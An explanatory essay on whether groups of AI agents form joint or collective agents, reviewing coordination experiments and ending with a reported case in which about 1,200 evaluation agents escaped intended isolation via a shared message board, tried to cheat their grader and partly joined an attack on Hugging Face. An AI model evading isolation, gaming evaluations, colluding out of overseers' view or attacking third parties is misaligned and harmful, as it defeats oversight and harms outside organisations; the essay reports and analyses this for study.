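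Suppose the actor can go left or right. Going left leads to a valley 20% of the time and going right leads there 70% of the time; otherwise the system ends up on a hill. The reward appears 90% of the time in the valley and 10% of the time on the hill. An accurate critic predicts 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26 for left and 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 for right. An observer then swaps the rewards of the valley and the hill:

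| | Critic's prediction for left | Critic's prediction for right | Actor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | 0.26 | 0.66 | right |
| Swapped rewards | 0.74 | 0.34 | left |

Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a model with a single reward-maximising agent predicts both choices for every setting of the probabilities. The pair is therefore an agent whose goal is the reward. This explains why the whole system plainly had a reason to influence where it ended up, even though a standard check on each part's incentives had suggested that neither part did. It also shows why inspecting the members of an AI group one at a time might miss the group's goal.

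The test can also measure how closely a group resembles an agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their country should pollute. They changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. The baseline prediction was no change.

| How the country decides | Reduction in prediction error |
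|---|---|
| Citizens report their preferences, with payments that make honesty worthwhile, and the country picks the level with the greatest total benefit | 95.0% |
| The median vote wins | 88.6% |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | −9.3% |

The first result has a proof, because under that rule the citizens' preferences add up to a preference of the same form. The second result is weaker. A neural network translated the citizens' preferences into one adjustable number for each country, and some choice of those numbers will exactly reproduce any set of pollution levels. A flexible enough network could therefore fit almost any rule that always gives the same result for the same preferences. The random rule fails at least partly because it can give different results for the same preferences. Jørgensen and colleagues present the simulation only as a proof of concept, and a stricter test would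 limit how freely the translation can vary.

Even so, the method gives an observer another way to examine a group besides reading the messages between its agents. One suggested use is in debates where two models argue opposite sides to help a judge find the truth. If changing the judge's reward shifted both debaters' arguments as if a single agent with one goal were choosing them, the debaters might be colluding. (Measures of synergy instead test whether a group's behaviour carries information that no individual member's behaviour does.) A significant limitation is that the method describes groups that have settled into an equilibrium, so it doesn't naturally cover agents that are still adapting to each other.

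### Four groups of AI agents

Applying both approaches to four kinds of AI group gives different answers in some cases:

| Group | Joint agency? | Group agent by List's conditions? | Collective agent by the causal test? | Does mutual modelling make the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator with obedient sub-agents | no | hardly, since the orchestrator is the agent | yes, with the orchestrator's goal | no |
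| Voting panel of copies | no | yes, if it keeps its views and acts on them | depends on the voting rule | no, and it may do harm |
| Ant-like swarm | only in a minimal sense | doubtful | not if every member's policy is fixed | no |
| Coding agents A and B | yes | no | only if they reliably find the best combination | yes |

An orchestrator splits up a task, gives each piece to a sub-agent and combines the results. Like the graduate student, the sub-agents may know nothing of each other or of the overall aim, so on most accounts they don't act jointly. Salomone-Sehr's account is an exception, because it requires only a common plan. Modelling the whole system as one agent with the orchestrator's goal would predict its behaviour well, but calling it a group agent adds little, because the orchestrator's beliefs and goals already explain what it does. The orchestrator may model its sub-agents,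 but they only have to follow instructions.

The panel is a better candidate. Suppose each copy reads different evidence and votes without knowing that the others exist. A script applies the premise-based procedure, records the panel's views and releases the code when those views support release. The record represents the world, the script and its instructions set the goal, and the release is an action. The panel can therefore meet List's conditions and be a group agent even though its members never act together or model one another. Whether it passes the causal test depends on the script. If the script followed one randomly chosen copy each time, and the copies disagreed, a one-agent model would predict the panel's behaviour poorly.

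Mutual modelling might even weaken this group agent. Once the copies know the rule and can predict each other's votes, they can vote strategically, and the panel's decisions may follow their preferences again. Copies that read the same text and always give the same answer never face the discursive dilemma, but their panel is effectively one model voting three times, so it has no views of its own.

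Imagine a swarm of small agents that tidy a codebase. Each marks any file that nothing seems to refer to, and deletes any file with three marks. None of them represents the others. Butterfill and Sinigaglia's simplest view would count this as acting jointly, since the marks coordinate the deletions. It is harder to say whether the swarm is an agent. In *Hierarchical Agency*, Jan Kulveit asks whether attributing beliefs and goals to a collective is useful for predicting it. It often seems to be for an ant colony, but it isn't for a random crowd.

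Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if no member's policy would change in response to changes in the other mechanisms. This counts against the swarm being an agent. The proof assumes that every change in the simple model corresponds to a real one, and that the simple model keeps every detail of what the group responds to. Suppose another team starts using some of the files in a way the swarm can't detect, so that deleting them now breaks the program. The swarm would keep deleting them, whereas an agent that wanted a working program, and whose policy responded to the change, would stop. Real ants are a less clear case, since evolution changes their rules over many generations. The result also might not apply to a swarm of language-model agents if its members read about the damage and changed how they worked.

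A and B differ from the other three groups because they model each other, but that alone doesn't make a pair into an agent. A reader's review below Kulveit's piece gives an example in which two players each choose heads, tails or a coin toss. Tossing can be the best choice for a player who expects the other to anticipate anything more predictable. But it could never be the uniquely best choice for a single agent controlling both players, because tossing both coins gives a random mixture of the four possible results, which can't be better than the best of them. So each player can be pursuing a goal even if the pair as a whole isn't.

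Even an identical goal isn't enough to make two agents one. Jørgensen and colleagues analyse a version of Hi-Lo, the game with the fast and slow date formats. If A and B each give the best response to the other's choice, they can get stuck with the slow format. One agent controlling both choices would never pick it, so the pair fails the test. If each instead chooses as though the other will see its choice and respond in the best way, both choose the fast format and the pair behaves as one agent. This requires each to have an accurate model of what the other wants and how it will respond, so here mutual modelling does turn two agents into one by the causal standard. It wouldn't help if the two formats were equally good, because the agents could still pick different ones.

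List would presumably still call this joint action, since the pair has no views apart from A's and B's. They could change that by keeping a file of decisions, reached by a premise-based rule, and agreeing to act on whatever it contains. The pair might then adopt a format that neither would have chosen. The copies of A could set up the same arrangement among themselves, with a rule about which copy may speak for the rest. B would then know who can release it from a promise, and a copy that disagreed would be like an employee who dislikes a contract the company has signed.

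## Experiments on common ground and mutual modelling in language models

An arrangement like this works only if the agents understand each other while setting it up and then keep track of what they agreed on. Since 2025, researchers have tested how well language models do this. In most of the experiments, they give two agents different pieces of a problem and count how often the agents solve it together.

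### Four puzzles for two agents

Hernandez and Wilson (2026), in *PARLEY*, adapted four puzzles from psychologists' studies of how people communicate and coordinate. Both agents in every pair used GPT-4o. They could look at screenshots, use tools and send each other text messages, and they had 30 turns to finish. The experiment included 100 conversations for each puzzle.

| Puzzle | What each agent has | GPT-4o pairs | People in similar tasks |
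|---|---|---|---|
| Tangrams | One sees four abstract figures in order. The other must reproduce the sequence without seeing it. | 34% | 78–96% |
| Map | One sees a map with obstacles. The other has to move across it without seeing it. | 55% | about 87% |
| Grid | Both see the same grid and must match a pattern, but one can place only crosses and the other only circles. | 73% | about 80–90% |
| Scene | Each sees a version of one picture with two objects missing. Together they must find all four. | 80% | about 70–85% |

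Overall, the pairs succeeded in 60.5% of conversations. The human figures come from studies with different formats and participants, so the comparison is rough.

Hernandez and Wilson then had GPT-4o read every conversation, including the successful ones, and list the errors. It found 1,621, about four per conversation, and a clustering program sorted them into six types. Verification errors made up 34.7%. These include declaring the task finished too early, blaming a problem on the wrong thing and losing track of the current state. Another 17.4% were grounding errors, which are vague, wordy or repetitive messages that fail to produce a shared understanding.

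In one conversation about the grid puzzle, the checking tool reported one remaining difference, but both agents declared that the grids "perfectly match" and blamed "an error in the verification system".

These two agents may well have had common ground by Stalnaker's definition, since each accepted that the grids matched and could read that the other accepted it. But the grids did not match. Many verification errors are failures to check a shared view against the world, so the 34.7% doesn't measure how often common ground was missing. The grounding category comes closer, but it describes the quality of the messages, not what either agent took the other to believe.

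These shares don't show why pairs failed either. Verification errors appeared in 89.3% of successful conversations and only 70.3% of failed ones, perhaps because successful pairs checked their work more and so had more chances to make such errors. After Hernandez and Wilson controlled for the puzzle and the other error types, verification errors were associated with failure. Grounding errors appeared in 42.1% of successes and 62.7% of failures. The largest difference was in failures to use feedback, such as resubmitting an already rejected answer, which appeared in 21.5% of successes and 78.5% of failures.

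Some agents also gave in to their partner when they disagreed, even when they had been right. People tend to make the opposite mistake and assume that their partner sees what they see. If an agent accepts whatever its partner proposes, the pair will agree easily, but their agreement is poor evidence that either has understood the other.

Hernandez and Wilson ran 200 more conversations with extra instructions, such as confirming shared understanding before proceeding and changing strategy after two failures. The success rate rose to 70.5%. Because the instructions targeted all six types of error at once, it is unclear how much of the gain came from better grounding.

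A pair can also fail because GPT-4o misreads a screenshot, which has little to do with its partner. To distinguish such errors from failures of coordination, researchers need to know how well one agent does when it has all the information.

### Two halves of a maze

Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025), in *The Collaboration Gap*, made this comparison with 32 models. Each model first attempted six-by-six mazes alone with a full map, then alone with two maps that each hid about half the squares but together showed them all. Finally, two copies of the model each received one of these maps and had to find the route by talking, agreeing on every move. The score measured how far along the route they got, so a pair that stopped two steps short on an eight-step route scored 0.75.

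Half of the models were nearly perfect with the full map, and only about a third did significantly worse with two half-maps. But almost all did significantly worse when paired with a copy of themselves. Distilled models, which are small models trained to imitate larger ones, tended to have the largest drop in performance. Part of the drop may come from the rule that a pair has to agree on every move.

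In one conversation, two copies of Grok-3 exchanged coordinates such as (1,2). One meant row 1, column 2, while the other read it as column 1, row 2, even though they had the same weights. The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same squares on either reading, so at first nothing looked wrong and, as with the rerouted flight, neither party knew there was anything to ask about.

Davidson and colleagues also compared opening messages from o3 and GPT-4.1-mini, both of which can solve mazes alone. o3 defined a coordinate system, stated where the start was, asked for the missing squares and proposed what to do next. GPT-4.1-mini only explained what the symbols meant, and its pairs did much worse. In a larger sample, conversations with more grounding of this kind had better outcomes, even after allowing for the model family and the length of the route. Having a stronger model write the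 first few messages before a weaker one took over closed much of the gap, though those messages may have helped with the route as well as the wording.

These results are about grounding in Clark and Brennan's sense, meaning whether partners come to use terms in the same way. They don't show how deeply the agents model each other, because a pair that has settled on coordinates could finish the maze without either agent considering what the other expects of it.

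### Exchanging moves or probabilities

In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents could solve such mazes with much shorter messages. In one version, each agent sends only the move it favours. In another, it sends a probability for every possible move.

Their theoretical argument for probabilities works even with three coins. Alice sees the first and third coins, and Bob sees the second. They have to answer a yes-or-no question, and the probability that "yes" is correct depends on the coins:

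- It starts at 50%.
- It goes up 20 points if the first coin is heads, and down 20 otherwise.
- It goes up 15 points if the first two coins match, and down 15 otherwise.
- It goes up 10 points if the number of tails among all three is even, and down 10 otherwise.

Suppose the coins land heads, tails, heads. The probability of "yes" is then 50 + 20 − 15 − 10 = 45%, so the better answer is "no".

| Speaker | Exchanging probabilities | Exchanging answers |
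|---|---|---|
| Alice | 70% | yes |
| Bob | 55% | yes |
| Alice | 45% | yes |

Alice starts at 70% because the last two adjustments average out to zero when she doesn't know Bob's coin. Bob infers that her first coin is heads, and since his own coin doesn't match it, he says 55%. Alice can work out from this that Bob's coin is tails, and she arrives at 45%. If they exchange only answers, Bob says "yes" whichever way his coin lands, so Alice learns nothing from him. They then end up with the worse answer in a quarter of cases.

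This works only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that moves an agent rates at 70% are right about 70% of the time. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano on 30 mazes. When the models stated their probabilities, only GPT-4.1-mini did better than it did with moves, and only slightly. The researchers then trained a small program on 100 other mazes to correct each message using the one before it. With corrected messages, all four models solved at least twice as many mazes after four rounds as with uncorrected ones.

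Some of this gain came from a quirk of the mazes, in which the correct move was right or down 97% of the time. A crude correction replaced any message that favoured left or up with equal odds on right and down. It worked about as well as the trained program for GPT-5.4-nano and slightly less well for GPT-5.

Longer messages didn't help. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano solved almost no mazes when they received their partner's full response, although GPT-5.4-nano can solve over 85% when given the whole map.

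Shi and colleagues measured how well agents pool private information. Overconfidence would also affect two coding agents, A and B, that should merge only if they are more than two-thirds confident in each other. If B says it is 80% sure when it should say 60%, A may merge when it should hold back. An agent with a good model of its partner could discount B's overconfidence, but in the study an outside program did this for both agents.

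### Following a human group's common ground

In *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026) made language models onlookers to a task in which groups of four people built a structure from large Lego blocks. Three members of each group each saw a picture of one side of the target structure. The fourth handled the blocks but saw no picture, so the group had to combine what its members knew.

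The researchers labelled what people said, where they pointed and which blocks they moved. They gave these labels to Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-5-mini, and used GPT-5 when GPT-5-mini left out answers. The models had to infer either the structure or what the group jointly accepted about it.

The score, from 0 to 1, measured the overlap between a model's list and the reference list. If both lists have ten items and share five, the score is 0.5. With all of the labels, Qwen3-4B averaged 0.67 on the finished structure, Llama 0.47 and the GPT-5 models 0.25, although the GPT-5 models had scored highest of the three when given only the block moves. On the group's common ground, the three averaged between 0.14 and 0.36 over whole conversations.

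This last result is hard to interpret because the reference list came from rules that assume people believe what they see, do and say, and that count a belief as common ground once two members accept it. The beliefs these rules produced matched the finished structures with an average score of only 0.37, so when a model disagrees with the rules, either could be wrong. The rules also don't require the two members to know that they agree, so they track overlapping acceptance more than common ground in Stalnaker's sense. And an agent might be good at building common ground with its own partner but poor at following other people's, or the reverse.

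### Ten agents and a hidden number

Other experiments test whether a group works differently when its members think about each other. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a guessing game in which every agent names a whole number and the group tries to make the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents can't talk, see each other's guesses or find out how many others there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

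Agents that all reason alike will struggle in a game where the numbers they pick must add up to a target. Suppose there are ten agents and the target is 213. If all ten pick the same number in any given round, the total is always a multiple of ten, so they can alternate between 210 and 220 forever. Human groups solve the game by settling into different roles.

Riedl ran 200 groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, agents got only the rules. In the persona condition, each agent also got a name, an occupation and a personality. In the third, agents got personas and were told to think about what the others might do, which calls for theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others.

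To compare how the groups coordinated, Riedl distinguished redundant from synergistic information in the agents' guesses. Information is redundant if each of two sources provides it separately, as when two people have read the same weather forecast. It is synergistic if the sources provide it only in combination. For example, if a prize depends on whether two coin tosses match, knowing one toss doesn't help predict whether the prize is won, but knowing both is enough to work it out.

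Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, write the total information that two sources X₁ and X₂ give about an outcome Y as

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic.

The information from X₁ alone is the redundant part plus the part unique to X₁, and similarly for X₂. Researchers can measure the joint total and the two single totals, but that gives three equations for four unknowns, so they have to define one part separately. They often set redundancy equal to the smaller of the two single totals. In the coin example, each coin alone gives 0 bits about the prize and the pair gives 1 bit, so the redundant and unique parts are 0 and the synergy is 1 bit.

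In the guessing game, Riedl measured how well each pair's current guesses predicted the pair's next guesses. Groups in all three conditions, including the plain one, had more synergy than shuffled versions of the same data, so synergy alone is not a sign that agents are modelling each other.

Agents with personas differed more consistently in how they guessed, and instructing them to think about others increased these differences. One agent justified starting near the middle by citing its persona's experience of "corraling cattle." The agents' current guesses reliably predicted how far the group would be from the target in the next round only when they were told to think about others.

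But success did not differ significantly between the three conditions. A link to performance appeared only in a comparison across groups, where neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but groups with both did better (interaction coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). Each one-unit rise in redundancy multiplies synergy's effect on the odds of success by e^0.24, or about 1.27. One plausible reading is that redundancy keeps agents working towards the same total, while synergy stops them all making the same correction.

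Riedl adjusted for several possible confounders but acknowledges that these measures are hard to separate from performance, because they develop together during a game. The instruction's indirect benefit through synergy narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053). So the instruction changed how the groups coordinated, but the evidence that it helped them win is weak.

Llama-3.1-70B, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen3 succeeded about as often as GPT-4.1, while the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B mostly kept overshooting in both directions. Some Qwen3 agents reasoned endlessly about how to reconcile their own strategy with the group's feedback, and in some cases about what the others were thinking. This is close to the regress occurring in practice, in an agent with no rule for when to stop.

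Riedl and Rosas discuss the same games without running new ones. They argue that anyone claiming a group is more than the sum of its parts needs evidence of synergy. But they caution that the theory doesn't determine what counts as a part, which outcome to predict, how far ahead to look or how to define redundancy, and each choice can affect the result. A full decomposition also becomes impractical with six or more sources, so a study of ten agents has to rely on pairs and triples and can miss patterns among larger groups.

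They add that synergy requires the parts to differ, because copies that always do the same thing can supply only redundant information. Synergy can also disappear when one part fails.

The game measures coordination across a group but doesn't show what any agent believes about the others. Riedl points out that synergy also arises in very simple systems whose members have no beliefs about each other, including some models of how things spread through a population.

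### When thinking about a partner gets in the way

In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) controlled how deeply each agent reasoned about its partner. Two agents, both using Llama-3.3-70B, chose between two options in each of 15 rounds. Both got 5 points if they chose differently and nothing if they chose the same, so a perfect score was 75. Each agent saw only its partner's last choice, and the game started with both having made the same choice.

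Suppose both last chose left. What an agent does next depends on its order of reasoning:

| Order | What the agent expects | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Makes no prediction and reacts to the last round | Switches to right |
| 1 | The partner is order 0 and will switch | Stays on left |
| 2 | The partner is order 1 and will stay | Switches to right |

When an order-0 agent played an order-1 agent, one switched, the other stayed, and they scored 75. Two order-1 agents each waited for the other to switch and scored 0. Giving both agents a deeper model of each other didn't help, since two order-2 agents both kept switching and also scored 0.

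Mu and colleagues conclude that partners should be exactly one order apart. In this game, though, agents of even order switch and agents of odd order stay, and partners do well when they do different things. An order-0 agent would therefore also do well with an order-3 agent, a pairing the researchers didn't test. Still, being one order apart also helped in a more complicated game, where such pairs took 44 to 51 steps on average to cook and deliver a soup. Other pairs took 84 to 100 steps, and the limit was 100.

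The researchers also built an agent that tracks which order best predicts its partner and responds to it. It scored at least 70 with every partner whose order was fixed. But two such agents scored 0 when both used the simplest updating rule, because each kept adjusting to the other at the same time. The coding agents that swap between the merge messages and the file would have the same problem. A rule that sometimes chose at random raised the pair's score to 68.

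Matching orders mattered less when Mu and colleagues added a third option and made the model's choices more random. Two order-1 agents then scored 54, while an order-1 agent paired with an order-2 agent scored 46.5 at its lowest. With three options, two choices work with any choice the partner makes, so an agent has less need to predict the partner's choice exactly.

*Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Kostka and Chudziak, 2026) describes a test in which three agents delivered food, medicine and security to the districts of a simulated city. Some agents had to write down what they expected the others to do. Some also had to write down their own beliefs about the game, and a logic program checked these beliefs for contradictions.

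Adding predictions about others and a record of the model's own beliefs affected models differently. GPT-4o did well with or without these additions, and GPT-3.5 improved when it had both. Llama-3.1-8B did best with predictions alone and got worse when it also had to record its beliefs. Weaker models often predicted wrongly and then acted on their predictions. Kostka and Chudziak didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant, so their results show only that such additions can help or hurt.

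### Training agents to keep a record

Chen, Liu and Amato (2026), in *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration*, trained each agent to keep a running summary of what it has seen and heard, instead of prompting it for one. A small additional network in each agent updates the summary every turn. During training, this network learns to predict hidden facts about the task, the partner's next action, or both. The agent uses the summary when it acts.

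| Task | No record | Partner's actions only | Task facts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering resources in Minecraft | 78.4 | 83.7 | 88.9 | 92.8 |
| Building a bridge in Minecraft | 80.6 | 89.3 | 84.8 | 94.4 |
| Answering from sources in different languages | 45.1 | 50.9 | 51.6 | 53.2 |
| Answering from several sources | 47.6 | 49.4 | 53.3 | 58.5 |
| Operating a simulated phone | 59.2 | 64.5 | 70.4 | 77.5 |
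| Reorganising files | 58.9 | 64.6 | 71.2 | 73.0 |

(The two question-answering rows show how well answers matched, and the others show the percentage of successes.)

The full record added between 8 and 18 points. On five of the six tasks, predicting facts about the task helped more than predicting the partner. The exception was the bridge task, where two agents build towards each other from opposite sides and each needs to know what the other is about to do. On the question that required several sources, predicting the partner added less than two points.

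The bridge task had only three test maps and the resource task seven, so the exact gains are uncertain even with repeated training runs. Having a partner did not always help much. On the questions in different languages, one trained agent working alone scored 51.9, almost as much as the best pair. Chen and colleagues expect little benefit from the record when agents can see nearly everything or when the task is short.

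This is good evidence that modelling a partner's actions can help. But "my partner will place the next block" is only a first-order belief in the terms used for A and B, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent also benefits from representing what its partner expects of it.

### Beliefs or patterns of talk

Language models learn from human conversation, in which people often say things like "just to confirm". A model could reproduce these phrases without keeping track of what its partner has understood.

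For *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) had 40 people each work with GPT-4.1 on a series of puzzles. One partner described a pattern of four pieces, and the other had to find the pieces among 24 and arrange them. The same pieces came up in all four test puzzles, so a pair could develop names for them. In classic studies, human pairs become more efficient as they develop shared names. The pairs with GPT-4.1 were more accurate when the describer could see the other's progress, but they didn't become significantly more accurate from one puzzle to the next. With so few pairs, the study could have missed a modest improvement.

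Poelitz and colleagues argue that a model can repeat its partner's terms simply because they are already in the conversation. Succeeding at a joint task is therefore better evidence of common ground than using the same terms. But it isn't conclusive, because two agents with compatible habits can succeed without it.

A better test would keep the conversation the same and change only what the partner knows. If an operator told o3 that its partner already used o3's coordinate system, and o3 still used its first message to define the system, the definition would look like a habit. If o3 skipped the definition, something in the model would be tracking what the partner knew. GPT-5 did something similar in the card game with shared stories, where it mostly stopped alluding to the stories unless it knew that another player had them.

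Riedl and Rosas also cite evidence from inside the models, where researchers found separate representations of different agents' beliefs, along with components that combine them when one agent's beliefs depend on another's. This suggests that models can represent beliefs, at least in the thin sense that applies to software, but it doesn't show that they use these representations when they work with a partner. Mu and colleagues' agents did act on an explicit prediction about their partner, but only because the researchers had built a step that produced one.

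So the models' main weakness may be that they don't reliably represent a partner's beliefs unless prompted, rather than that they can't. Neither copy of Grok-3 asked whether its partner could be reading the coordinates the other way round, though both could probably have answered that question easily if someone had put it to them.

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that language models "cooperate readily but coordinate poorly", and that neither larger models nor the usual ways of adding reasoning reliably fix this. Davidson and colleagues, however, found that larger models and those that reason at length tended to do better. There were exceptions such as Grok-3, which did worse than the smaller Grok-3-mini.

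All of these experiments used models that are old as of December 2026. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, the Llama 3 models and o3 are several generations behind GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. Even the newest models tested, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano, are small versions of a model that OpenAI has since replaced. Current models would probably solve many more of the mazes and puzzles, so the success rates are a poor guide to what is possible now. However, a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, also showed the gap between one agent and two in Mediratta and colleagues' coding tests.

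## A case: 1,200 agents on a shared message board

In most of those experiments, researchers paired the agents up or told them they belonged to a group. In July 2026, a much larger group formed without anyone planning it. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity evaluation and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages on shared infrastructure, and in less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They were trying to cheat the evaluation, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly to look for something that would help.

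### What the investigators had to work with

The main source is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. About 95% of the agents they studied ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, so most had the same weights and differed mainly in their contexts.

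The investigators had the contents of the main board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that produced them, so the record is nearly complete for the dates they covered, July 7 to 13.

Interpreting it was harder because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and the investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. METR found that these analysts made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. It warns that they may have exaggerated how coordinated the activity was, and it can't rule out that they lied. Exaggerated coordination is the most worrying of these biases for the question of joint agency, because it would make agents acting separately appear to be acting together.

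METR and OpenAI agreed to limit the investigation to seven questions. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the report. It allowed direct quotation of only 30 snippets of the agents' reasoning, which means much of the reasoning appears only in paraphrase. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves, so they couldn't change what an agent knew about its peers and see whether it then behaved differently. That would have been the best test of whether the agent was modelling its peers.

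### Names, requests and handovers

The agent that started the board had concluded that its task was impossible. It noticed that other agents were using the same infrastructure, reasoned that they "may solve same or related tasks", and left a message asking for ideas. The message was so terse that METR thought it would be hard to understand without more context. Other agents understood it anyway, and 53 of them posted 1,188 messages within three hours. They may have understood it because they were copies of the same or similar models working on similar tasks, and so already had a lot of communal common ground.

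Agents gave themselves names, often based on their tasks. About ten hours after the board began, an agent with the same task as the founder arrived and chose a name that would tell the two apart. This suggests that it expected readers to wonder who was writing.

METR counted nearly 25,000 messages directed at particular agents. In one exchange, an agent asked a second agent to share a technique it thought the second had claimed to have. The second explained that it was working on a different program, offered to review the first agent's work instead, and listed the details it would need. This is the kind of repair Clark and Brennan describe. The second agent had worked out what the first wrongly believed and what would help it.

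The newcomer with the founder's task had a much larger budget, so it could run for longer. The founder reasoned that the newcomer could take over its research and posted its notes. The newcomer read that the founder had already checked something, decided not to check it again, and thanked the founder. Each relied on the other when it acted, as action-stamped common belief requires, although their runs overlapped. Other agents left information that their peers could receive only after the sender's run had ended.

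Several agents accidentally set off an alert that the others would think was real. One of them realised that its test had confused the others on the board and that it had to correct this at once. To realise this, an agent has to notice that the others' beliefs now differ from its own, so this is fairly good evidence of second-order belief, at least in the thin sense that applies to software.

On July 13, another agent found that a login it had been using for the attack had stopped working. It reasoned that it should tell the others, and posted that this approach no longer worked. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes derived a duty to tell the others in such cases from their definition of joint commitment, but the agent may just have picked up a habit of reporting results.

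Even the founder apparently misread its peers, thinking that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time and not fully realising that its own message had inspired them.

### How mailboxes caught on

On the evening of July 9, an agent created a mailbox for messages addressed to it and announced this on the board. No agent ever posted in the mailbox. In Clark and Brennan's terms, the announcement was a presentation without an acceptance.

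About five hours later, a second agent had trouble with the number of messages at the top level of the board and came up with the same idea, apparently independently. It recognised that this was "not the existing convention", created an inbox and posted instructions for using it. A few minutes later, it treated its own proposal as common ground and tried to reply to a peer by writing to that peer's inbox. It found that the peer didn't have one and went back to posting at the top level.

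The peer first used the second agent's inbox about five hours after that, and later created one of its own. A few hours later, an agent elsewhere on the board set up an inbox. Within seven minutes another agent had inspected it and copied the design, reasoning that a short list of messages would be easier to read than the whole board. Its inbox eventually held 124 entries. By METR's rough count, more than 19,000 messages had gone through mailboxes by the end of July 13.

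Both agents announced what they had done, but the first mailbox failed and the second succeeded, apparently because someone answered the second. An agent has little reason to write to an inbox unless it expects the owner to look there, and a reply is good evidence that the arrangement works.

### The missing owner

Agents also developed conventions for managing shared resources. They wrote HOLD to ask others to wait and VETO to block a proposed step, and they called the agent responsible for a particular file or piece of work its "owner".

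One team had prepared a shared file that only its owner was supposed to write to. The file disappeared, and the owner didn't respond. A teammate tested its own copy in the meantime but hesitated to put it in place, asking, "Is violating single writer worse than missing?" It noted that some of the team had wanted to wait, though the consensus was to go ahead. It then recalled that another teammate in a similar situation had waited for a certain time before stepping in, so it decided to do the same and announced a countdown. Nobody vetoed this, and it restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate for taking over and said it would hold off writing and monitor the file.

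This is the best example of joint agency in METR's report. The teammate could have restored the file immediately, but it treated the owner's role as a constraint and looked for an exception the team would accept. The precedent was part of the team's personal common ground. The countdown also depended on mutual modelling, because silence counts as consent only if the others know the announcer will take it that way. By agreeing to hold off, the owner avoided the problem that made the adaptive agents fail in Mu and colleagues' experiment, where both partners adjusted to each other at the same time.

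Another agent considered emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset and asked the board for consent or a veto. A second agent vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first complied. (Both were probably taking part in the wider attack, so this is better evidence of respect for a convention than of good ethics.)

### Vetoes, holds and signatures that failed

An agent could also follow the same conventions without giving others a real chance to object. One agent proposed a riskier step and said it would go ahead unless another agent vetoed it, but allowed only about 40 seconds. No veto came, and it went ahead. It had followed the same procedure as the teammate with the countdown, but the other agent could hardly have read the proposal and replied in time, so its silence was not evidence that it agreed.

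Many agents ignored holds. One agent noticed this and decided to keep respecting a hold that others were breaking. Another had issued a hold but found that someone had overwritten its team's work anyway, and it couldn't tell whether the culprit was reckless or malicious. Nobody on the board could enforce a hold, so holds restrained only the agents that read and accepted them.

Readers also couldn't be sure who had issued it, because anyone could post under any name. On July 13 an agent admitted that it had impersonated another by mistake and set off something it hadn't intended. Soon afterwards, agents began to add cryptographic signatures, which let a reader check that a message came from the holder of a particular key. Nineteen agents published keys and signed 429 messages in all. At least one agent checked several signatures before acting. Another wondered whether to verify a signature,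 apparently went ahead without doing so, and reported that it had acted on "SIGNED" authorisation.

Even a valid signature showed only that the message came from whoever had first claimed that name, not that this agent had any right to give the order. The agents on the board never settled who had the right to cancel or authorise what, and the models in Wei and colleagues' tests often went wrong on this too.

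### A false belief that lasted for days

Within hours of starting the board, agents had found answers that OpenAI's grader would have accepted. They didn't rely on these answers because they believed the grader would also check how each agent had got its answer. OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this, so most of the group's work over the following days went into trying to solve a problem that didn't exist.

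The belief was reasonable. Graber (2026) points out in *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* that the published paper on the evaluation does describe such a check. The agents understood the paper correctly but wrongly assumed that OpenAI was following it.

The agents passed this belief on to one another, which is evidence that it was common ground and not just something many of them had picked up separately from the same paper. The founder told its successor that the grader was strict, and the successor organised its work around this. Agents called a grader of this kind "causal", and said that an agent was "poisoned" once it had seen its answer by the wrong route. They could use these words without explaining them, as people do with things they assume the others accept. The belief also constrained what agents did, since some warned newcomers not to look at their own answers.

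Like the party guests who accepted that a glass of water was a martini, the agents could coordinate well around something false. The mistake did no harm at the party, but on the board it made the group's cooperation largely pointless, and the better the agents coordinated, the more work they put into it. They knew they were unsure about the details of the grader and put a lot of effort into investigating it, but they never found out the one fact that mattered.

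### An agent pressed to keep its word

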